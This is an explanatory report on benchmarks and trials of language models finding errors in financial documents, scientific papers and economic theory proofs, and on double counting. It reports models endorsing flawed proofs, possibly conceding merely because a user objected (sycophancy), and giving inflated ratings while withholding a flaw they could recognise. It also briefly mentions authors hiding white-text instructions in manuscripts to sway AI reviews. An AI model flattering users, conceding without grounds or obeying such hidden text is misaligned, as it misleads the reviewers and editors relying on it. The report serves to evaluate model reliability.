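One of the calculation errors concerns the annual demand for artificial hip joints. The document gives a total of 285,995 units, made up of 102,264 of one kind, 173,303 of another and 1,042 of a third. These add up to only 276,609 because the last figure should be 10,428. A reader has to add the figures to notice this error, but can see that the date April 31 is wrong without calculating anything.

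The scoring rule probably exaggerates GPT-4o's weakness, because a flag counted only if the model also named the right type of error. One document gave the amount of waste burned by incinerators in square metres a day. GPT-4o flagged the phrase but got no credit because it called the mistake a format error instead of a unit error. A total that doesn't match its parts could reasonably be labelled either "calculation error" or "inconsistent numbers", so GPT-4o may have flagged more of these errors than the table suggests.

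GPT-4o also answered without reasoning through the problem first. With the smaller models, the researchers could switch this reasoning on and off, and it made a large difference. Turning it on raised Qwen3-14B's precision from 25% to 51% and its recall from 29% to 38%. The model still found only 13% of the calculation errors, but 43% of the calculation errors it reported were real.

Two second-year finance students checked 100 of the documents and found 44% of the reasoning errors, while GPT-4o found 57%. But about 85% of the reasoning errors the students reported were real, compared with 28% of GPT-4o's.

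Models did much worse on long documents. The best F1 score was 60% on industry research reports, which are short, 15% on prospectuses for share listings and under 10% on bond prospectuses. The documents also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. In a separate breakdown by position, six of nine models did worst on errors in the middle of a document. So a mistake on page 60 of a spending review is probably harder for a model to find than the same mistake in the summary.

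Alharbi's audit of August 2026 also reported results by type of error. It tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, on 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when its p-value is 0.08 (the usual cut-off is 0.05), and 36% of the numbers in an abstract or introduction that contradicted the results. Qwen caught 28% and 1%, respectively.

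Neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a neural network gets deeper when the tables show it rising. The equivalent in policy writing would be a paragraph that says crime is falling when the table below it shows crime rising. Adding the figures to the input made detection worse. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

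In both tests, the models did well on errors visible within a single sentence and badly on many that require a sum or a comparison with another page. The pattern has exceptions, such as the contradictory dates, most of which GPT-4o found, and it looks weaker in a better model. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, built on GPT-5, found 67% of planted errors in formulas and derivations, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in ordinary text and 54% in cross-references. There were only 90 errors in all, so these categories differ by only a handful of errors. But the tables category includes miscalculations and mismatches between a table and the text, and 62% is far above GPT-4o's 22% for calculation errors.

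The same checker found one error that could not be detected from the document alone. A 2018 paper gave the size of a set of word pairs as 30 million, when it was about 0.3 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so it must have learned the right size in training. Detecting a wrong source figure usually requires a lookup, but a model may recognise the error without one if the true figure is well known. This can't be relied on for obscure figures, such as a council's unemployment count.

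### Does it help to ask for errors?

Alharbi's models did poorly partly because of how he prompted them. His first prompt requested an ordinary peer review, and the two models together detected 12.1% of the errors. His second prompt added an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the figures themselves. The detection rate rose to 22.2%. It rose from 11% to 22% for Qwen reading text alone, and from 18% to 25% for Pixtral-Large.

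Models seem to give general approval when asked for a review. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers in the sample an average of 3.4 out of 10. Both models gave them at least 7, about the same as they gave the accepted ones. Xi and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a review and did better when asked for errors. An analyst who asks a model "what do you think of this?" about a report is asking for a review, which is the less effective way to find errors.

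A more specific request can also produce more false alarms. He and colleagues asked models to check a whole document either for every type of error at once or for one type at a time. Averaged over five models, asking about one type at a time raised recall from 28% to 37% but cut precision from 37% to 16%. A model asked to look for unit errors may well report one even if the document has none. Alharbi doesn't report the number of mistaken objections under either of his prompts, so some of the gain from his verification prompt could have come with a similar loss of precision.

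### Errors that authors really made

Planted errors can differ from real ones, and in finance the mix of error types is certainly different. He et al. counted 187 errors in a comparison sample of 50 real financial documents. Over half were surface slips, and only 18% were reasoning errors. A model will therefore find a larger share of all the errors in an ordinary document than of those that could mislead its readers.

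Zhang and Abernethy tested five models that were available in May and June 2025 on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a critical error. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. A model was counted as finding the error only if two AI judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that one of its reported problems matched the author's withdrawal notice.

| Model | Found the admitted error | Estimated precision | Cost per paper |
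|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 30% | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 35% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 23% | $0.03 |
| o4-mini | 38% | 27% | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 36% | $0.16 |

Claude scored low largely because it reported no problem at all in 65% of the papers. When the researchers gave it the papers' source text instead of PDFs, it found the admitted error in 24% of them, so part of the problem was difficulty reading the PDFs. The same change made little difference to o3. When a model finds no errors in a PDF, it may have failed to read the tables and formulas.

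Running o3 on all 245 papers cost about $16, or 13 cents for each admitted error it found. But it flagged nearly five problems per paper, or ten for every admitted error among them. If an expert needs twenty minutes to assess each problem, finding one admitted error takes more than three hours of expert time.

The precision figures are rough because there was no complete list of the papers' errors. The judges also had to decide whether each reported problem was real, and a problem counted only if both accepted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 55% of the problems o3 reported, while o3 accepted only 37% of its own reports. The papers came overwhelmingly from mathematics, physics and computer science, with only ten from other fields, so the test provides almost no evidence about economics.

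Bianchi and colleagues reported a precision of 83%, far higher than any of these models achieved. Their checker is newer and runs in two stages. One copy of GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, and a second removes those it classifies as false. The researchers instructed both copies to report only mistakes with a clear right answer and to ignore matters of judgement, such as the design of an experiment. People, not AI judges, decided which reported mistakes were real.

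Much of the difference, though, probably comes from what each study counted as a mistake. Zhang and Abernethy asked for the most critical problems in a paper, while Bianchi and colleagues accepted any objective mistake, including a typo in a formula or a reference to the wrong table. Human reviewers thought that only 86 of the 316 flags in the Bianchi study (27%) could affect a result or mislead a typical reader, even in papers where the checker had already reported something serious. The checker's labels would help to sort the flags. It marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially serious, and the reviewers agreed about 62 of them.

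This checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of the 2,500 AI papers it examined. The average number of flags per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. About one in six flags was false in the sample that people checked, but the checker also missed 40% of the planted errors, so the true number of mistakes could be higher.

The Black Spatula Project had the same problem with checking flagged errors. It had analysed around 500 papers when heise online published *No more calculation errors*, which summarised a report in *Nature*. According to parts of that report quoted by the blogger lennxa in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, analysing a paper cost between 15 cents and a few dollars, and the system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. Experts had to check every alleged error, and Newman described finding those experts as the greatest bottleneck.

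lennxa thinks this is a small issue. In his example, a system scans 100,000 papers and reports 100 errors, of which 10 are false, so people have to look at only 0.1% of the papers. The argument works if the system reports something in one paper out of a thousand. A checker like the one built by Bianchi and colleagues, with nearly five flags per paper, would produce almost half a million flags from the same 100,000 papers. To get down to lennxa's workload, someone would have to make the system report only the gravest errors, and that would mean trusting its judgement of which errors are grave.

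### What counts as a false alarm?

A model's score depends heavily on how the test treats false alarms. *SciReview* scored the same models under several rules. When false alarms were not penalized, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 62%. When a single false alarm disqualified the whole run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. If a disqualified run scores zero, at least 45% of Gemini's runs must have had no false alarms, since no run can score above 100%. The experts also rated Gemini's reviews the best overall.

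Gemini would be the better choice for an office that sends the model's objections straight to a report's author, because the author might stop reading them after a few baseless ones.

| Test | Newest models in the published results | Treatment of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No penalty, but at most ten flags per paper |
| He and colleagues, main test | GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B | A flag was false unless it matched a listed error and its type |
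| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Pixtral-Large | Not counted |
| Zhang and Abernethy | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A flag was false unless two AI judges both accepted it |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 | People decided |
| *SciReview* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ignored under one rule, disqualifying under another |

Some of GPT-4o's false alarms in FinED-Bench may have been genuine errors. The 50 real documents in the comparison sample contained nearly four mistakes each, and the experts may not have marked every such mistake in the other 973 documents.

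Alharbi's audit and FinED-Bench both came out in August 2026 but mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier. The GPT-4o results from He and colleagues date from May 2025. The same team later tested GPT-5, but only on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors, where it reached 50% recall and 57% precision. GPT-4o had higher recall and much lower precision on the Chinese documents, but the two sets are too different to show which model is better at finding errors. The published scores for FLAWS also stop at models from 2025, and FLAWS warns that a fixed set of papers will become outdated as new models train on more recent text.

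Of these tests, only *SciReview* used models from 2026, and more capable ones have appeared since. The low scores from the older tests are therefore weak evidence of what a current model would miss. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that AI agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Such finds are good evidence that the agents can catch errors that human readers overlooked for years, but they don't show what share of all errors the agents find.

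## Can language models find errors in economics research?

Toda (2026), an economist at Emory University, tested several language models from spring 2026 on four published economic theory papers in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* Each paper contained an error that he had helped to find or correct.

### The missing step in Tirole's proof

The oldest of the four is Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. In Tirole's model, people save for retirement by investing in capital or by buying an asset that pays a rent, such as land. The asset has a bubble if its price is higher than the value of its future rents. Proposition 1(c) concerns economies where the interest rate would settle below zero if the asset didn't exist. According to the proposition, the asset must then have a bubble. The proof assumes that there is no bubble and looks for a contradiction,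 roughly like this:

1. Without a bubble, the asset is worth exactly the value of its future rents.
2. In each of three possible cases for the interest rate, that value per person shrinks towards zero.
3. The rents then hardly matter, so the interest rate approaches the level it would have without the asset, which is below zero.
4. At a negative interest rate, an endless stream of rents would be worth an infinite amount, which is impossible.

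Step 3 doesn't follow. In one of the three cases, the interest rate could rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to nothing. The rents would then be tiny, but so would people's savings, and the rents could still take up a large share of them. Similarly, a household's phone bill can fall towards zero and still take up half the household's income if that income falls just as fast. Tirole did assume that an economy near its long-run position returns to it, but that assumption doesn't cover an economy far from it.

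Toda and Pham published a counterexample in the journal *Econometrica* in May 2026, along with extra assumptions that make the result true. They found the error without AI, and Toda then tried to get the models to find it.

Toda asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether the proof was logically correct, and it answered yes. When he asked why step 3 followed, it gave an argument that treated Tirole's assumption about nearby economies as if it held everywhere. Toda pointed this out, explained that the rents make the economy's path harder to predict, and then described the case in which capital shrinks to nothing. Gemini still defended the proof, this time by citing a standard assumption about how productive the first units of capital are. It changed its answer only when he uploaded the published correction.

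Claude Opus 4.8 also first called the result correct. After a few challenges it agreed that the proof had a gap, but it couldn't construct a counterexample. When Toda gave it the key formula from the published counterexample, it produced a numerical example that violated one of the proposition's assumptions.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was more critical from the start. It listed several problems and described the proof as not fully rigorous, but the result and core logic as correct. Toda then quoted step 3 and asked why it followed. After that one prompt, the model identified the right case, and after several more it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

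ChatGPT's counterexample is much better evidence than the models' agreement. A model may concede whenever its user objects, which is a form of sycophancy, and Toda didn't test for this by objecting to sound steps. Anyone with the training can check a counterexample against the proposition's assumptions, and ChatGPT's passed that check while Claude's failed.

### Three more papers

Proposition 4 of Narayana Kocherlakota's 1992 paper on debt limits is true, but the original proof goes wrong. It relies on the idea that a quantity that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. Two of the models eventually offered the same example of a quantity that doesn't:

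aₜ = sin(√t)

This swings between −1 and 1 forever, but more and more slowly. The change from one period to the next is at most 0.05 by period 100 and at most 0.005 by period 10,000, so the jumps have no minimum size.

Gemini and Claude produced that example only after Toda challenged them. ChatGPT Pro found the error on the first prompt, which asked it only to check the proof of Proposition 4. It gave a similar counterexample and then a correct proof, which Toda considers more elegant than the one he and Kocherlakota published in 2023.

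Toda's objection to the third paper, by Miao and Wang (2018), concerns a definition. He says the paper claims to explain "rational bubbles", a term that usually means a price above the present value of an asset's dividends, but its model has no bubbles in that sense. A policy report can make the same kind of mistake if it defines "affordable" homes one way in its summary and another way in its tables. Miao and Wang have published a reply, and some referees of an earlier comment by Toda and a colleague thought the issue was only semantic, so this case is better described as a dispute than as an admitted error.

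Toda co-wrote the fourth paper with Stachurski. The proof of its Proposition 5 was wrong, and in 2020 they published a correction that strengthened the assumptions.

| Paper and question | Gemini's first answer | Claude Opus 4.8's first answer | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985): is the proof correct? | Yes | Yes | Nearly; missed the real flaw |
| Kocherlakota (1992): is the proof correct? | Yes | Essentially yes | No; found the flaw and repaired the proof |
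| Miao and Wang (2018): does the model have bubbles in the standard sense? | Yes | No | No |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019): is the proof correct? | Yes | Yes | No; found the main gaps |

The first three answers in the Gemini column came from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Toda was disappointed with them and switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro for the last paper, but it also endorsed the proof. If the bubble dispute counts as an error, Gemini's initial answers missed all four errors, Claude's missed three and ChatGPT Pro's missed one.

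### How much guidance did the models need?

In his abstract, Toda writes that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance". This seems to conflict with his own results for ChatGPT Pro, which needed only the first prompt to find the errors in the Kocherlakota paper and the Stachurski and Toda paper. In his introduction, he limits the claim to Tirole's paper, and his experiments support that version.

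The two statements are consistent only if the first prompt already counts as substantial guidance. It did help, since it always directed the chat models to the faulty result. The prompt about Miao and Wang went further by quoting the paper's claim, giving the standard definition of a bubble and asking whether the paper's model met it. But asking a chat model to check Proposition 4 gives it much less help than explaining which line of the proof looks wrong.

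A user who doesn't know where the error is could get the same help by asking about each proposition in turn. On this evidence, ChatGPT Pro would have caught the Kocherlakota and Stachurski errors and missed Tirole's. We can't tell from the trial how many sound propositions it would have questioned, because Toda tested only results he believed to be faulty. ChatGPT Pro's first answer on Tirole raised several points but missed the one that mattered, so the number of false alarms may not be small.

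The trial was also very small. One expert chose four papers he knew intimately, had one conversation with each model about each paper, and judged the answers himself. Toda acknowledges most of this and adds that the models had different prices, settings and tools.

ChatGPT Pro may also have seen the answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The corrections to the Kocherlakota and Stachurski papers date from 2023 and 2020, so the training data may have included them. For the test on Tirole's paper, Toda turned off ChatGPT Pro's memory and web search, and he ran the test in the month the correction appeared. But a working paper with the same correction had been online since July 2025, so contamination is still possible. Toda's best evidence that ChatGPT Pro worked out its counterexample is that the counterexample differed from the published one.

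Contamination would mostly make the models look better than they are. It casts some doubt on ChatGPT Pro's successes, but it can't explain why every model first endorsed Tirole's result. The models' initial failure on Tirole is therefore the more reliable finding, though it concerns only one paper.

Human reviewers had missed these errors too. Ten referees and advisers evaluated the Stachurski and Toda paper for four journals, and as far as Toda can tell from their reports, none of them read the proof. He concludes that a reasonably competent person with a model like ChatGPT Pro would probably outperform a typical referee. He may well be right, but his trial didn't test this, because he knew where each error was before he began and an ordinary referee wouldn't. A better test would give the same papers and models to economists who had never heard of the corrections.

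### Is doubting a theorem the same skill as proving one?

Weak mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the failure on Tirole's paper. By the time of Toda's trial, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had settled a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October 2026 the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain puzzles (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

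A model trying to prove a conjecture has a definite goal and hasn't finished until every step is in place. If it writes the proof for a program such as Lean, which checks each step mechanically, the program rejects any gap. A model reading a published paper starts with a complete argument that is mostly right. It has to find the one doubtful inference, and it can summarize the proof fluently without finding it.

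ChatGPT Pro's work on Tirole's paper fits this account. It didn't identify step 3 as a problem until Toda asked why the step followed, but it then did the hard mathematics, finding the bad case and building an economy in which the proposition fails. On Kocherlakota's paper, it both identified the problem and did the mathematics, unless it was reproducing the correction from its training data. That flaw may have been easier to notice because it is a false general claim about sequences, while the flaw in Tirole's paper depends on how one particular economy behaves far from its long-run position.

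One way to confirm a suspected error in a paper's proof is to have a model rewrite the proof for a mechanical checker. The rewrite should fail at step 3 of Tirole's argument, because no valid derivation exists. This wouldn't have helped with Miao and Wang, because a proof checker accepts whatever definition of a bubble it is given, and the dispute is over whether economists should use the word "bubble" for what Miao and Wang define.

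*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a similar limit in producing new theory. In its protocol, Claude Opus 4.8 derives results and, in one version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tries to refute them. These methods test the mathematics, but not whether the results are economically meaningful. The output that looked most finished was also the least verified, so judging a model's derivation by how well it reads is risky.

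Models have improved since Toda's trial, and a current one might find Tirole's error without help. But newer models may have trained on the correction, which would make a rerun on the same paper hard to interpret, so a fair test now needs an error that nobody has written about.

### Refine and the journals

Toda also tried Refine, a commercial service that writes referee-style reports on papers for $50 each. He first came across it after *Econometrica* had conditionally accepted his and Pham's correction to Tirole, when the editor ran the manuscript through Refine and asked them to comment on the report. Toda thought the report was sophisticated but found incorrect statements in it.

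That is a fairly safe way to use an unreliable checker. The human referees had already reviewed the paper, so nobody was relying on Refine to approve it. The report went to two people who knew the proofs well enough to reject its mistakes quickly.

Toda uploaded Tirole's paper to Refine without hinting at which result to examine, so this was the trial's only test of finding the error in a whole paper. Refine's report raised several issues, which Toda considered nitpicking. Its chat function did better, agreeing after several exchanges that the proof was incomplete and, with few hints, building a counterexample that was correct apart from some missing details. Toda left Refine out of the other three tests because of the cost.

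*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that Refine and similar services don't document how they work internally and explicitly say they are no substitute for human peer review. An open-source alternative, OpenAIReview, costs about $4 a paper.

Publishers have been more cautious about what referees do on their own. Some journals forbid referees to upload submissions to an AI model, mainly to protect confidentiality. Toda thinks such bans are outdated and hard to enforce, and suggests that journals ask authors to post their papers publicly before submitting them. Klotzbücher and colleagues raise another risk, that an author could hide instructions in a manuscript, for example in white text on a white background, to make a model's review more favourable.

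### Does a model agree with expert evaluators?

Most economics research that reaches policymakers is empirical, and its weak points are more often in the data and methods than in a proof. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their ratings and criticisms. Klotzbücher and colleagues gave about 60 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro with the rubric the experts had used. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words for each paper, then score it from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. It received only the PDF, so it couldn't reanalyse the data as a replication team would.

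The researchers could compare GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings with the experts' ratings for 45 papers. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Comparison of overall ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 Pro and a single expert (estimated) | 0.44 |
| One expert and another | 0.43 |

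The second row is the fair comparison with the third, because the first row averages the experts' ratings, which removes some of their individual quirks. GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, since two experts sometimes rated the same paper 30 or 40 points apart. All three correlations are also uncertain because there were so few papers.

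GPT-5 Pro did less well when the comparison took account of the size of the gaps between ratings. By that measure, its correlation with the experts' average was 0.34, against 0.57 between experts. It tended to give scores closer to the middle of the scale to papers that experts thought were very good or very bad. Its ratings were also higher, averaging 81 against the experts' 74. This matters for finding errors, because a paper with a serious flaw should get an unusually low score.

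In their October 2025 slides, *Public Research Evaluation*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang described one such paper. The paper maps where forests could regrow naturally, using a statistical model trained on regrowth between 2000 and 2016. Two experts scored its methods 20 and 30 out of 100, while GPT-5 Pro scored them 90 and praised the modelling as robust.

Both experts had noticed leakage, where a prediction uses information about the outcome it is meant to predict. One of the paper's inputs was land use in 2015, when much of the land that regrew was already forest, so this input partly recorded the outcome. That would make the statistical model look more accurate than it could be at predicting future regrowth, when later land use isn't yet known.

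The researchers then opened a chat with GPT-5 Pro, with web search turned off, and asked it to look for methodological errors. This time it found the leakage and named the land-use variable. It could evidently recognise the flaw but hadn't reported it when asked to rate the paper. Alharbi saw something similar when he told models to check a paper's numbers instead of just reviewing it. The GPT-5 Pro case is only one example, though, and the researchers chose it because the gap between the ratings was so large.

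To compare criticisms more systematically, Klotzbücher and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, list the most important problems in each of 14 papers. They then counted how many of the experts' main concerns appeared on the model's list. The model raised nearly all of the concerns on some papers, but on others it missed important ones or raised points that were not on the experts' list.

The extra points aren't necessarily false alarms. *Results*, an online supplement to the study, explains that The Unjournal's managers had condensed the experts' reports into a short list of priorities. A point that one of the experts had made could fail to match because the managers left it out.

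The count of missed concerns is also uncertain, because the researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro itself to match the points. They counted a concern as covered if the model scored the match at 30% or more, so a vague remark about data quality might count as covering a specific complaint about leakage. The researchers had started to check the matches by hand, and their early results agreed with the model's.

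### What an irrelevant paragraph can do

A checker often has to work out the answer itself to tell whether a paper's answer is wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested that ability with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without.

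Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that models can't train on them, but a much simpler invented one illustrates the idea:

> A firm is the only seller of a product. At a price of £P it sells 100 − P units a day, and each unit costs £20 to make. What price maximises its profit?

The correct price is £60. It is still £60 if we add that the firm spent £4,000 on market research last year, because that money is gone whatever price the firm charges. A model that spreads the £4,000 over the firm's sales and adds it to the cost of each unit will get a higher price.

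The models answered 58.7% of the original problems correctly. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and the other barely changed. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage. Another AI model graded most of the answers, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, which was even larger on the problems that a fixed rule could grade.

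Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate, but they weren't clearly better protected:

| Type of model | Correct on the original | Correct with the irrelevant passage | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection against distraction, because the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. He also warns that this doesn't prove the types of model are alike. The same results look quite different in relative terms. The passage reduced correct answers by 17% for models that reason by default and by 31% for those with no reasoning mode. A model that reasons is still the better choice for a user who wants the fewest wrong answers, but distractions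 can still reduce its accuracy.

Among responses that had to include an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46% when the passage was present. The final answer still followed from the stated reasoning about 85% of the time, with or without the passage. An analyst who checks only whether a model's conclusion follows from its reasoning would therefore miss most of these failures.

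Accuracy also fell most on the problems that the models had rated as easy, dropping by 17.6 points on the quarter they rated easiest and by 6.1 on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because the models never solved many of the hardest problems even without the passage, so accuracy on those couldn't fall. But the result still suggests that an office shouldn't skip human review just because a model rates a calculation as easy.

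None of these problems required a model to find someone else's mistake, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well models check work, but it allows a rough estimate. Suppose an analyst has a model rework 1,000 derivations, 50 of which are wrong, and investigates every case where the model's answer differs from the report's. Suppose also that the model never repeats a report's wrong answer. At 58.7% accuracy, the model would flag all 50 wrong derivations but also about 392 of the 950 sound ones, so only 11% of the flagged derivations would be wrong. For the most accurate model on the original problems, which got 83.4% right, that share would be 24%. Adding the irrelevant passages lowers the average model's share to 9%, and a real policy report has far more than 37 words of irrelevant text around each calculation.

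## Can language models detect double counting?

Double counting is a structural error in which a total includes the same benefit, cost, person or output more than once. No published test seems to measure how often language models notice it, so the best evidence comes from related tasks in accounting and research design.

### Three totals that are too high

Suppose a farmer grows wheat without buying anything and sells it to a miller for £1. The miller sells the flour to a baker for £3, and the baker sells the bread for £6. Total sales are:

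£1 + £3 + £6 = £10

But the £6 price of the bread already includes the £3 the baker paid for flour, and that £3 includes the £1 the miller paid for wheat. Economists therefore add up value added, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms:

£1 + (£3 − £1) + (£6 − £3) = £6

Estola and Vepsäläinen (2020) explain in *National Accounts as a Stock-Flow Consistent System Part 1* that national accounts subtract these purchases because the total would otherwise count firms' production several times. If the miller and the baker merged, nobody would sell flour any more and total sales would fall to £7, but the country would produce the same bread and value added would still be £6. A company that owns both businesses has to make the same correction in its consolidated accounts by leaving out sales between its subsidiaries.

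The second case is harder:

> The rail line will save passengers time worth £100 million and raise local house prices by £80 million, a total benefit of £180 million.

Homes near a new station may cost more because buyers expect shorter journeys. An owner can stay and enjoy the shorter journeys or sell the home at a higher price to someone who will, but can't do both. The £80 million that sellers gain comes from buyers. If the whole price rise reflects the time savings, the benefit is £100 million and the report overstates it by 80%.

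The overlap could also be smaller if, for example, only £50 million of the rise reflects shorter journeys and the other £30 million reflects a park the council opened in the same year. BITRE, an Australian government research body, notes that land values near mass transit often rise, but that the timing and amount vary considerably and the effect of transport is hard to separate from other causes. A checker can therefore tell from the passage that there may be an overlap, but not how large it is.

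In the third case, a training scheme reports 6,000 participants and a job-search scheme reports 5,000. If 2,000 people took part in both, the number of people reached is:

A + B − people in both = 6,000 + 5,000 − 2,000 = 9,000

The costs of the two schemes still add in full. If they cost £22 million together, dividing by the double-counted number of people gives £2,000 a person, while dividing by the correct number gives about £2,440. If the report doesn't give the overlap, the number of people could be from 6,000 to 11,000. The right objection is then that the total is unknown, not that it's wrong.

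### What may an analyst add together?

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, tells analysts to consider who receives each benefit and who bears each cost. It treats taxes, grants and similar payments as transfers, in which the recipient gains exactly what the payer loses. Analysts can count them as both a cost and a benefit or leave them out.

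The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A2.1 Wider Economic Impacts Appraisal* allows analysts to use a rise in land values only for developments that depend on the transport scheme, such as homes on a site that nobody could build on without the new line. That rise captures benefits to the new residents that the standard estimate of time savings leaves out, so the analyst can add the two figures. Figures labelled "time savings" and "land values" can therefore overlap in one report but not in another.

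The table applies the two sets of guidance to some common pairs.

| Two components | Can they be added? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' time savings and higher prices for existing homes | Not safely | The prices may reflect the time savings |
| Existing passengers' time savings and higher land values on a site that depends on the line | Yes, after subtracting losses elsewhere | The land values reflect benefits to new residents |
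| Business travellers' time savings and the resulting rise in GDP | No | The rise in GDP is the same saving under another name |
| The value of a park, estimated from nearby house prices, and the rise in those prices | No | Both figures measure the same price rise |
| Fuel saved and lower carbon emissions | Yes | Using less fuel frees resources, and the lower emissions are a separate gain |
| A project's benefits and the extra spending by people it pays | No | Almost any public spending has this multiplier effect, so it doesn't help to compare options |

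The last row isn't strictly double counting, but a checker still needs to know the rule behind it. HM Treasury also tells analysts to assume that new jobs go to people who leave other jobs, unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. Counting every job a project creates as an extra job for the country would usually break that rule.

### How to look for an overlap

A person or a model could check a total like this:

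1. List every component, with its unit, its period and the page it comes from.
2. For each one, write down who gains, what they gain and when.
3. Write down who pays. A gain for one person that is a loss for another adds nothing to the total for society.
4. Trace each component to its cause, and look for the same hour, person, tonne or pound under two names.
5. Ask whether one component would disappear without the other. If journeys got no faster, would house prices still rise?
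6. Subtract the overlap, or say that its size is unknown.

Step 2 doesn't reveal the double counting in the rail line example. Passengers gain time and homeowners gain money, so the two benefits seem to go to different people. The overlap appears only in steps 3 to 5, which require some knowledge of why house prices rise.

Carbon credits show why step 4 looks for a shared unit rather than a shared word. *A Blockchain-Oriented Software Engineering Architecture for Carbon Credit Certification Systems* (2026) explains that the owner of a solar farm can sell a credit or use it in the company's own environmental claims, but not both. Once the owner sells the credit, the environmental benefit belongs to the buyer. Suppose the owner sells credits for 1,000 tonnes to an airline and still reports the cut as the farm's own. Adding the two companies' reports gives 2,000 tonnes, although emissions fell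 by 1,000. One report may call the tonnes "avoided emissions" and the other "purchased offsets", so a search for a shared word could miss the double counting.

Double counting is sometimes detectable because the total exceeds a known limit. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) describes double counting in electricity as consumers' reports together overstating how much clean power there was. If companies claim 120 units of clean power and generators produced only 100, at least 20 of the claimed units are duplicates. This check misses double counting that leaves the total below the limit, and many policy benefits have no such limit.

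Double counting is also harder to catch when the components are pages apart. A rail appraisal might value time savings in its transport chapter and house prices in its regeneration chapter, then add them in a summary that gives only the two amounts. Every figure agrees with the text around it, so nothing prompts the reader to compare the two amounts the way a contradiction between the chapters would.

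Double counting is easier to detect when a document states what causes each economic effect. The UK's *Transport Appraisal Guidance WebTAG Consultation Document* introduced a requirement for promoters to explain how a scheme would produce its economic effects, partly to reduce the risk of double counting. A model that has this explanation can compare the causes directly instead of having to supply them from its own knowledge.

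### What do accounting tests suggest?

Accounting is the nearest field with published tests, though none seems devoted to overlapping benefits, value added, multipliers, carbon credits or consolidated accounts. *FinMaster* (2025), a set of financial tasks for language models, describes reconciling the accounts of companies in one group as ideal for automation. This reconciliation includes finding sales between subsidiaries, as in the flour case, so it would be a good place to start testing models for double counting.

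The closest result comes from *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented companies. The models had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce a balance sheet. GPT-5, run with low reasoning effort, did best and got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right.

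The researchers also planted 23 kinds of contradiction in some bundles. In one kind, two documents used the same reference number for incompatible transactions. The models flagged this and named it correctly in 68% of 60 attempts. Across all 23 kinds, they did so in 72% of attempts, ranging from 23% for unsupported tax claims to 98% for bank statements with the wrong closing balance.

When two different items share a reference number, a model can match the number. Double counting is the same thing listed under two names, and those names may have no words in common, as with "time savings" and "house prices". That suggests the rail line's overlap would be harder to notice. But economics textbooks and official guidance discuss such overlaps, so a model may recognise a standard one from its training. The 68% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to how well models detect double counting.

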